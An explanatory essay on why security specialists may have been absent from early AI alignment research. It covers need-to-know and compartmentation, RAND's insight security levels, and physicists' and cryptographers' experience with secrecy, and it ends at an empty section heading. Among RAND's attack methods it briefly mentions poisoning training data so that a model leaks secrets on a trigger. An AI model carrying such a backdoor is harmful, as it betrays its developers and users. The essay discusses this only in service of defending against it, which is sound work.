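# Open publication in machine learning and rationalist communities, and the need-to-know culture of security work

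## Open publication, need-to-know security and the question between them

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It grew out of two communities that prized openness. One is machine learning, the branch of computer science that trains programs on data. Its researchers post their papers as preprints, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review. The other is the rationalist community, the people and organisations that formed around LessWrong, an internet forum where members post long arguments publicly and strangers criticise those arguments in detail in the comments.

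People who protect secrets against a capable adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service, tell colleagues only what their tasks require, split projects into compartments, and investigate newcomers before letting them in. Few people with that training seem to have taken part in early alignment research. One explanation is that their culture did not fit with the field's open one, so they stayed away without anyone deciding to exclude them, but other causes could have produced the same absence.

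### What openness buys a science

Researchers work largely for credit. A preprint carries a name and a date, which helps to settle who had a result first, and nobody can cite work they have not seen. Publication also exposes mistakes to people with no stake in the result. A student who reruns a published experiment and gets a different number can post the discrepancy within days. The author's own team shares the author's assumptions and might have missed it for a year. Publication helps with recruitment too, because outsiders can learn a field from its papers and find out whom to contact. This probably matters most in a young field with few university courses.

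Arthur Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites in *Information Hazards* (2011), argues that openness in peacetime strengthens a country, even militarily, whatever its rivals do. Kantrowitz also distrusted the people who argue for secrecy. He wrote that access to deeper secrets brings status in their world, which gives them a personal reason to see danger in publication.

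### What need-to-know, compartmentalization and vetting protect against

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets a piece of information only if their task requires it. In the *need-to-know* entry of NIST, the US standards agency that collects the official wordings, the term covers a decision that the holder of the information makes about each would-be recipient. A security clearance alone is not enough. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know* guidance, the rule limits the harm from "a trusted insider who goes bad", because a spy with a valid badge can betray only what colleagues have let him see. In the guidance's example, a friend who used to work on your classified programme asks how it is going. He no longer needs to know, so you may not tell him, though in a university department the same refusal would seem rude. The Marine Corps concedes that the rule conflicts with a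 natural wish to be friendly and helpful, and it obliges staff to report co-workers who repeatedly break it.

Compartmentalization means dividing information and staff into groups so that no one person can reveal the whole. American intelligence agencies say "compartmentation", which the glossary attached to the CIA's *Draft DCID No. 1/XX, Compartmentation* (1978) defines as formal systems of restricted access that protect sources, methods and analytical procedures. Unlike a need-to-know judgment, which concerns one person and one item, a compartment is a standing structure with its own membership list, meant to contain a breach. When the CIA began flying the U-2 spy plane in the 1950s, it set up a compartment called TALENT for the aircraft and its photographs, and in 1960 a presidential directive added a subcompartment, KEYHOLE, for what satellites collected. Someone approved only for the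 aircraft had no access to satellite pictures and so could not reveal them. *Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets*, an article in the journal of the US National Security Agency, gives a smaller example, in which the owner of a personnel database can release the names or the salaries so long as nobody can match one to the other. The protection fails if two offices that hold the same records choose different halves to hide.

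Agencies that use compartments have complained at length about the problems they cause. In *Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA*, the CIA (1977) attributed much of the surprise at Pearl Harbor to a compartment. A 1941 agreement on the distribution of intercepted communications named only nine recipients. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly see the decrypted Japanese messages, and nobody pieced the information together. By the 1970s, about 86 per cent of CIA employees had access to communications intelligence, but there were so many smaller compartments that it was hard to find anyone who knew of them all. The letters on a badge that showed an employee's clearances had become a status symbol, and an analyst without them could lose an argument by being told that he did not have all the clearances.

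It is less clear how much this hurt the work. Of 163 employees who answered the CIA questionnaire, 73 per cent said that they had never been denied codeword information, but longer interviews with people close to the system revealed more problems. The study's author thought that the psychological side effects reduced security on balance, but noted that few employees would dare to take codeword material home. The complaint has lasted, and *IC “Portfolios” Overcome Compartmentalization of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2018) describes new guidance from the Director of National Intelligence that grouped compartmented programmes together to counter excessive division.

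Vetting is checking a person's background and loyalties before giving them access. Under *Executive Order 12968, Access to Classified Information*, a US government employee needs a favourable background investigation, a demonstrated need-to-know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The investigation guards against admitting people who are already disloyal or whom an adversary could pressure. An older federal text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives an example of the second danger, in which an applicant's close family member lives in a foreign country and might come under duress there. The applicant may then be a risk without having done anything wrong.

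Investigators are supposed to weigh such facts together. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a factsheet from DCSA, the US agency that runs many of these checks, describes a review of favourable and unfavourable information about the whole person to judge whether they are "an acceptable security risk". The research organisation RAND counts 13 guidelines, from allegiance to finances. No single issue disqualifies anyone automatically, but adjudicators resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Academic hiring has no equivalent rule about doubt, and a field that recruits worldwide through open papers could expect to lose some able people under such a rule.

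### Methods, weights and deliberation

"Open" and "closed" are poor descriptions of a whole organisation, because it can share some things and withhold others. An AI developer can share or withhold its research methods (the design of a model, the training procedure and the tricks that made it work). It can do the same with the model weights, the learned numbers that constitute a trained model, which a thief can copy as a file. It can also share or withhold its internal deliberation, meaning the memos, arguments and doubts behind its decisions.

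A developer can publish its methods and guard the weights. OpenAI did this in 2020 with the language model GPT-3. A paper described the model's architecture, its sizes and the mix of its training data, while the weights stayed on the company's servers and customers paid to send queries to them. Other companies do nearly the reverse, releasing weights but disclosing little about the training data. Guarding the weights after publishing the methods makes sense when training is expensive, because a rival who has only the paper must still buy the computing power that a thief of the weights would not need. This protection weakens as training gets cheaper. It also doesn't protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which the paper may already have revealed.

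The case for closing deliberation is different, because secrecy can help people speak honestly. Bostrom cites Meade and Stasavage's study of the committee that sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve began to publish detailed transcripts of the meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. The study covers only one committee, whose words can move markets, and a research group's minutes would attract less attention. But a junior researcher who doubts a senior colleague's plan may well speak more freely in private.

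The two founding communities are open about different things. Machine learning researchers publish their methods, but an ordinary laboratory does not post its group meetings. LessWrong members deliberate in public, posting half-formed arguments to find out what is wrong with them. Need-to-know rules would affect machine learning researchers mainly when they publish, but would affect forum members much earlier, while they are still thinking.

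### Security work that publishes

Information security means preventing unauthorized people from reading, taking or altering information. Much of its theory descends from military classification, as *Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets* points out, and intelligence work relies mainly on restricting who knows what. Academic security researchers and hackers (people who probe systems for weaknesses, often without an institution behind them) instead made a practice of publishing the flaws they find. They reason that a flaw in a widely used program exists whether or not anyone announces it, that an attacker may find it independently, and that users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have never heard of. Academic cryptographers also had a dispute with the US government over the right to publish.

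People who handle software flaws disagree about when to disclose them. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sets out the positions. CERT/CC, which describes itself as the world's oldest coordinator of software vulnerabilities, mediates between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. Some companies prefer no disclosure. Under limited disclosure, the finder holds back technical details, such as working attack code, to slow attackers down. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, often with less than a day's warning to the maker. CERT/CC favours coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first, proposes a timeline, and publishes after a delay, ideally together with the repair. If the maker does not answer, the finder may publish anyway when the time runs out.

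During that delay, information is shared only with those who need to know. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* says participants keep asking "Who else needs to know what, and when?" But the process aims at publication from the start, and CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer the information is kept secret and the more parties have it. By contrast, American classified records of lasting historical value open automatically only after 25 years, and some categories open later.

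So "security expert" covers two different kinds of people. A specialist who has spent ten years presenting software flaws at public conferences would find a preprint server familiar, but a counter-intelligence officer might not. A mismatch with open research is much more plausible for the officer, and evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

### Information hazards

Both cultures have had to deal with true information that does harm. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The rationalist community took up the term early, since the edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012) wiki entry begins in June 2012. Using the term does not mean the community had procedures for handling such hazards.

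Bostrom sorts the hazards in two ways, first by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb was enough to guide a well-prepared physicist, and a rival learns even more from a demonstration that it works. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print, because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and gains from learning which ones worry the experts. Clumsy secrecy also creates this hazard. Peter Wright's rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The remaining categories are templates that others can imitate, signals about the sender, and vivid presentation that provokes reactions a dry account would not.

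Bostrom's second classification is by effect and covers adversarial risks, damage to social norms and markets, errors of reasoning, lost enjoyment, failures of computer systems and the dangers of technological development in general. For questions of secrecy, a simpler division cuts across these categories and depends on who is harmed. Some knowledge harms the person who learns it, as when a football result spoils a recorded match or news of a son's death in a distant war ruins a dying mother's last days. Other knowledge, such as a weapon design, harms third parties once it spreads, though the person who learns it may be unharmed. Need-to-know rules exist mainly for this second kind, but they can also protect people from what he calls a knowing-too-much hazard. After Stalin's wife shot herself in 1932, the state attributed her death to appendicitis. People who knew the real cause were in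 danger, and a court later sentenced to death two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate.

This is not a case for secrecy. Bostrom does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and he thinks the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it. When a response is needed, the best one may be to seek less information rather than hide more of it. For instance, a country far ahead in weapons technology may leak secrets faster as its lead grows, in which case further research would only speed both sides towards more destructive weapons. Bostrom also gives defenders of openness the argument that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that every convenient exception weakens them. On that view, a strict commitment to publish is itself a precaution against an information hazard.

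### The cultural claim and three rivals

The claim that culture kept security experts out of alignment research has four premises, the last of which doubles as its conclusion:

1. The communities that founded alignment research prized openness.
2. Security work requires secrecy.
3. People formed by one of these cultures avoid the other, or overlook it.
4. So security experts stayed out of alignment research without anyone deciding that they should.

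The premise about secrecy is true of intelligence work but only partly true of people who publish software flaws. "Avoid" also differs from "overlook" because it implies that a person privately decided against the profession. "Without anyone deciding" therefore has to mean that no organisation decided, whatever individuals chose.

If the claim is right, even organisations that had something to protect and money to hire security experts should lack them, and their records should contain no discussion of the matter. People on each side should describe the other as strange, or not mention it. Security specialists who publish their work should have arrived earlier, and in greater numbers, than former intelligence officers. Alignment research groups that adopted secrecy should have attracted those officers more easily than other groups did.

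One rival explanation is that leaders considered security and decided against it because they thought secrecy would slow research or the money would do more good elsewhere. If so, we would expect some evidence of the decision, such as a memo that ranks security below other hires, an offer of help turned down, or a policy that changes soon after a leader changes his mind. But organisations keep such discussions private, so a missing memo is weak evidence that nobody discussed security.

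Perhaps, instead, a small nonprofit could not match the pay that banks, technology companies and defence contractors offer security experts. If so, there should be advertised vacancies, candidates who withdrew over salary, and similar shortages in other well-paid specialities such as software engineering. Higher pay should also close the gap without any change in publishing habits. A post that stayed empty at a competitive salary would count against this explanation.

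The last rival explanation is that there was nothing yet worth stealing. An organisation that produces only public essays and mathematics has little use for a counter-intelligence officer. If so, we would expect organisations to start hiring security staff when they first hold model weights or unpublished insights that a competitor or a government would pay for, and companies with an open tradition to do so about as promptly as secretive ones. A long delay after that point would need some other explanation.

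These accounts are compatible, and some observations fit more than one. A low salary offer may reflect a small budget, a decision that security mattered little, or a manager who had never met a security specialist and did not know what they earn. The most informative evidence comes from organisations that had both money and something to steal, and from the order in which they acquired secrets, opened security positions and first hired security staff.

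## What need-to-know security would require of an AI laboratory

Whether security work requires secrecy depends on what a laboratory wants to protect, and from whom. The most detailed public account of the options is probably RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It describes five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, from ordinary office security to shielded buildings where staff might have to live. Each of these insight security levels (ISLs) corresponds to a class of attacker.

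Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate what a laboratory would probably have to do to keep a given insight from a given attacker. They leave the laboratory to decide whether the insight is worth that effort, and they accept that it might be better to publish some insights for the sake of science.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

In RAND's earlier work, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues could treat the weights as a file to be protected. From the second of their security levels upwards, a company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many kinds of theft. The file is also too large to steal with a hidden microphone or by glancing at a screen.

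An insight such as a new training method may exist in many places at once, including code on a dozen laptops, a design document, a thread in the company chat and the memories of the people who devised it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology.

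Some of the most valuable insights can be stated briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory may not be able to protect itself by securing only a few obviously valuable insights.

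Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen this technique before researchers published it in 2017 would have had an advantage in each later generation of models. Keeping it secret could also have hindered alignment research, because it was a method for making models do what people want, and other alignment researchers learned it from the 2017 paper.

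Insights also lose value over time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. When researchers decide how closely to guard an insight, they usually cannot tell whether another laboratory will find it within weeks or only after years.

### Twenty experts and five classes of attacker

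The levels rest largely on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues scanned the literature on AI security and past thefts of intellectual property, then held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the experts' views of the defences to look for levels that were too weak or too strong.

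The attacker classes come from the 2024 report, which calls them operational capacities, or OCs. ISL1 is meant to stop OC1, ISL2 to stop OC2, and so on.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
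| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate or industrial spy |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top priority |

OC3 also includes disgruntled employees, who have less money and skill than a syndicate but are already inside. The strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company can attract one without being a government's first priority. Even for ISL5, RAND says only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of the highest class.

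The list has 44 methods of attack, 38 of which come from the work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve people talking or someone watching or listening: former employees, elicitation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance from outside it. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model leaks secrets when it is given a trigger.

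Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning attempts to get secrets out of people, as the top threat. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and training an agent to apply for a job. Participants also worried about well-meaning employees who say too much over dinner or in a conference presentation. In elicitation, an adversary steers a friendly technical conversation towards whatever he wants to know. RAND considers AI researchers good targets for elicitation because their culture encourages open discussion and because they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

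Some evidence suggests that such methods work. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired hackers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. In 2025 American prosecutors accused an employee of a large technology firm of uploading its proprietary information and leaving to start a company. But the report has no figures on how often AI laboratories lose insights in these ways, so the ranking remains an informed opinion.

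The opinion also comes from a small and rather lopsided panel. Of the 20 experts, only one is listed for AI research and one for AI safety, compared with three for human intelligence attacks and eight for security engineering or leadership. The panel probably knew more about preventing theft than about what slows a research group down. Its ratings are also hard to check. One chapter describes a scale of 1 to 5, while another describes binary ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. The appendix cited for the full scores does not contain them. The researchers did not test any of the levels against a real attack.

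### One training trick at five levels

Suppose ten researchers at an AI company discover a rule for ordering a model's training data that cuts the cost of training by a fifth. The rule fits in two sentences. Ines, who selects data on another team, needs to know whether the saving depends on the kind of text she chooses. RAND's report follows a similar request through its security levels. If the company takes no precautions, Ines asks in the company chat, someone pastes the rule into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves a copy on her laptop.

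**ISL1** changes little in Ines's day. She logs in with a second proof of identity, the company encrypts and logs her messages, and software watches laptops for signs of intrusion. The ten researchers sign nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover insights. Ines can still open the other team's files and read the rule, and so can anyone who steals an employee's login.

At **ISL2** Ines can't open the ten's files, because they share them only with people who have a clear need. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The head sends Ines a summary of how the saving varies with the type of text, which is all she needs, and leaves out the rule. There is no formal compartment, so the arrangement depends on managers' judgement. Ines also takes a course in operational security, the habits that keep an adversary from learning secrets through people's ordinary conduct. She may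 not discuss sensitive work by text message or personal email, and she needs approval to add a browser extension. If one of the ten resigns, the company promptly cancels that person's access and reminds them what the nondisclosure agreement covers.

**ISL3** formalises the custom. The team's work becomes a compartment with a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and the ten members sign another nondisclosure agreement that names the compartment. The compartment's owner must approve the summary for Ines. Software records the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. If the team hires an eleventh member, the company screens that person's background first. Everyone works on company machines, without USB sticks, and clears desks and whiteboards before leaving. Inspectors make random checks, and other software flags departures from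 each person's normal behaviour. RAND expects staff to notice these constraints, but compares them to those already in place at defence contractors and other regulated firms.

At ISL4, security rules also cover private life. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. They need approval for foreign travel, and a security team may compare their journeys with their building records, meetings and messages. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on the rule. At work, the ten leave their phones outside, use no Wi-Fi and submit to searches on the way out. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. No one can open the most sensitive files alone, and two members of the team must approve the summary for Ines, whose copy carries a hidden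 mark that would identify her if it leaked.

RAND's measures for this level also include the "canary trap", in which the company gives people slightly different versions of a secret and waits to see which one leaks. This suits a long recipe with many settings better than a two-sentence rule. It would also make a research team uncomfortable, since in ordinary science giving colleagues a deliberately altered result is misconduct.

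At **ISL5**, Ines does not know who the ten are. She sends her question through an administrative office, two of the ten write the answer in a shielded building, a security officer reviews it, and two people together carry it to her on a storage device. The ten are not allowed to work on the rule from home or mention it outside approved rooms. They belong to no other sensitive compartment, and may have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving to one. The company might require them to live on or beside the site. Access is limited to people cleared under a single country's system, such as "U.S. persons", so some of the ten could lose the right to work on a discovery they made and still remember.

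That last difficulty applies at every level. Compartmentalization can cut the number of people who know the rule from several hundred to ten, but each of the ten still knows all of it. RAND argues for ISL5 on the grounds that an attacker would need a recruit in every compartment to assemble a company's knowledge, but one recruit is enough to obtain a single short trick. The laboratory then depends on having chosen the ten well and on noticing if one of them changes, which may be why the experts were so concerned about people.

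### Disagreements about buildings and about cost

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 and on the importance of compartments and watching for insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some participants with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money. Most participants from intelligence thought them essential against a hostile state.

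There is evidence for both views. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not find the device until 1952. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from silent video of a vibrating crisp packet. But the seal was a state operation against a government, and the crisp packet was a laboratory demonstration. A company that still leaves passwords exposed has easier problems to fix first, and RAND's panel judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords. The two groups may therefore have been picturing different attackers.

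The other dispute was about the drawbacks of strong security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts who wanted it generally admitted that it would damage productivity, collaboration and culture, while those who stressed the damage did not generally deny the need for security. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the damage in a particular organisation. More evidence about attackers would not settle that, because the answer depends on how valuable the insight is and how much the laboratory loses when its researchers stop talking to one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measure neither. In a separate study of how governments might regulate AI security, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

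Putting off the decision also has drawbacks, because shielded buildings and cleared staff can take years to arrange, and some of the work may need a government's help. RAND therefore advises companies that might one day want ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning now. A laboratory that has never employed anyone from the intelligence world might find even the planning hard.

### How much secrecy the premise can claim

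RAND's levels suggest that the cultural claim's premise, that security requires secrecy, is much truer at some levels than at others. ISL1 and ISL2 would stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals with what RAND calls a "minimal operational burden". Most of the measures are familiar office technology that an engineer could install without asking anyone to stop publishing. Formal review of papers and posts begins only at ISL4, and even there it covers only material that might touch on a sensitive insight. A laboratory could keep one trick secret at a high security level and publish the rest of its work.

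Though the burden is light, the same report calls the need-to-know sharing of ISL2 a "meaningful departure" from the open culture of many organisations. Ines loses perhaps an hour waiting for her summary, but she now needs a reason to ask for information that a colleague would previously have needed a reason to refuse her. People who think by arguing in public may find this harder to accept than a locked-down laptop. Some AI companies have accepted the change. Conjecture has adopted a written need-to-know policy, and OpenAI has limited which employees can see certain projects.

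A laboratory can also avoid much of the conflict by treating weights and insights separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a laboratory might reasonably guard its weights at the fourth level of the 2024 scale, against capable foreign agencies, while keeping its insights at ISL2. It would need serious security engineers for its servers, but most of its researchers could talk to each other much as before. Guarding insights more closely than weights makes less sense, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, and RAND counts suitable protection for the weights as part of protecting the insights.

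Some security work has aims other than secrecy. RAND's two reports are mainly about confidentiality, but researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argue that integrity gets too little attention. IAPS's *AI Integrity* defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise how a system behaves. A security expert who checks a model for a hidden backdoor is doing something close to alignment research, and could in many cases publish the method.

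Former intelligence officers have the experience most relevant to ISL4 and ISL5, but ordinary security engineers could have brought a laboratory to ISL2. The cultural explanation could still apply to those engineers if researchers misjudged what they would ask for. No public scale like RAND's existed when alignment research began, and a researcher who thought all security meant travel permits and bag searches might have turned away an engineer who only wanted to encrypt the laptops.

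## Two earlier sciences that faced secrecy: nuclear fission and cryptography

The cultural claim assumes that people trained in an open culture avoid secretive work or overlook it. Nuclear physicists in 1939 and academic cryptographers in the late 1970s published freely and came under pressure to stop. American physicists agreed to censor themselves about 16 months after the first request. The cryptographers mostly kept publishing and still became security experts.

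### Szilard's attempt to withhold the neutron results

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on letters and interviews, reports that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien.

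In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. If the split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Leo Szilard wanted to keep the subject quiet, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, replied "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explained that the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the danger down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

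On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned of the danger of bombs but said only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to withhold anything from publication. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

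The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to wait. When they heard about the French article, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He argued that if Columbia kept its results private while reading Joliot's, Joliot would eventually have to cooperate.

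On 31 March another friend, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had a result first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it although he doubted that it would work. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The organizers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

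The French refused. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists, but Weart found several other reasons. The French expected someone else to publish first, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They doubted that anyone could keep private copies out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An inaccurate press release had also given them the impression that the Washington group had already announced their result. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it had to include every laboratory able to work on the question. Apart from the belief in fellowship, these reasons could have persuaded someone with no objection to secrecy.

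The decision at Columbia fell to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who chose to publish partly because of a mistake by Rabi. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they were already spreading, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit, commissioned a study of the episode. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation,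 but that the delay may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### Why the physicists changed their minds

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard had helped create a government committee on uranium, but it left decisions about secrecy to the physicists. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they might censor themselves.

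Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He recognised that withholding work harmed young scientists more than famous ones. He told the committee's chairman that a physicist without a reputation should be compensated for giving up publication, perhaps with an addition to his salary.

That spring Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy, asked Fermi to comply. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably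 have changed the course of the war.

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a Berkeley paper describing the first step towards making plutonium. Its two writers had not seen the connection with bombs, but other scientists had, and some protested from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary plan. Authors would submit fission papers to his committee, which would circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the writers' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure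 six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

Breit's plan was much like the one Weisskopf had cabled to Paris. Both protected priority and let a small circle keep reading the papers. By June 1940, however, France was collapsing, and the request came from an Academy committee instead of a few refugees. The physicists' attachment to openness seems to have changed less than these circumstances. Fermi complied without agreeing, and Szilard and Teller later argued for open publication. It is hard to separate the effect of the war from that of the committee's greater respectability, though Lawrence's letter suggests that the war mattered most to him.

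Some of the people most willing to keep secrets were soon shut out deliberately. In June 1940 the uranium committee's chairman dissolved an advisory group that included Szilard and Fermi, neither of whom was an American citizen. He told the group he feared a congressional investigation if the government spent money on the advice of non-citizens and the project failed. By Szilard's account, American work on uranium stood still for the next six months. Eugene Wigner, a citizen but a recent one, wrote politely to offer his services on any defence matter except uranium.

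### Compartments and colloquia at Los Alamos

Under General Leslie Groves, the army turned the physicists' voluntary arrangement into formal rules. It told workers on the Manhattan Project, the bomb programme, only what they needed to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, they could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces Groves's rules for the press from his memoir. They barred not only technical secrets but anything that might draw attention to the project, for fear that a knowledgeable reader would guess the rest.

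The scientists resisted parts of this. The army first planned to run the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists would design the bomb, as a military unit. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to recruit Rabi and Robert Bacher on those terms, but neither thought a military environment suited research. Groves then signed a letter promising that the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943.

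Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where the senior scientists could discuss the whole problem, because he thought they could not solve it otherwise. He got the colloquia, but the Nuclear Museum stresses that the exception applied only "inside the fence". Groves may have found compartments easier to accept because he was managing much more than a research group. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that he saw the scientists' work as crucial, but as only one of many critical parts of the project.

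The army supplied the investigators and counter-intelligence staff, under an officer who had been a lawyer in civilian life, so the physicists did not have to become security specialists. They contributed their consent to the secrecy, and they gave it more readily when they could still argue with the colleagues they needed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

For a long time, mainly governments worked on cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea more briefly: "The enemy knows the system" (quoted on the web page *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Security should depend only on the key, a secret value that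 the users choose and can change.

Suppose an army gives the same cipher machine to 1,000 outposts and issues a new key every day, and the enemy captures one machine. If the design meets Kerckhoffs's requirement, the army only has to change the key, but if the messages were safe only because nobody knew how the machine worked, it has to replace all 1,000 machines. A key of 128 binary digits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. An enemy with complete plans of the machine would still have to search through them, unless he found a weakness in the design. Cedarville University's textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that Kerckhoffs expected systems to reach the enemy sooner or later, through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering.

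The principle tells the designer to assume that the enemy has the cipher, though it does not oblige anyone to publish it. A cipher that remains secure under that assumption can be published safely, so researchers can study ciphers openly and become experts without access to secret information. A professor can describe a new cipher in a journal, and a student on another continent can try to break it without a security clearance. If the student succeeds, the professor, the student and the journal's readers all learn something. If many capable people fail over several years, users have some reason to trust the design.

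Kerckhoffs's principle protects people who send messages, so it helps a government only with its own communications. An agency that wants to read other countries' messages would prefer those countries to keep using weak ciphers, and published research may help them stop.

### The dispute over academic cryptography, 1977 to 1982

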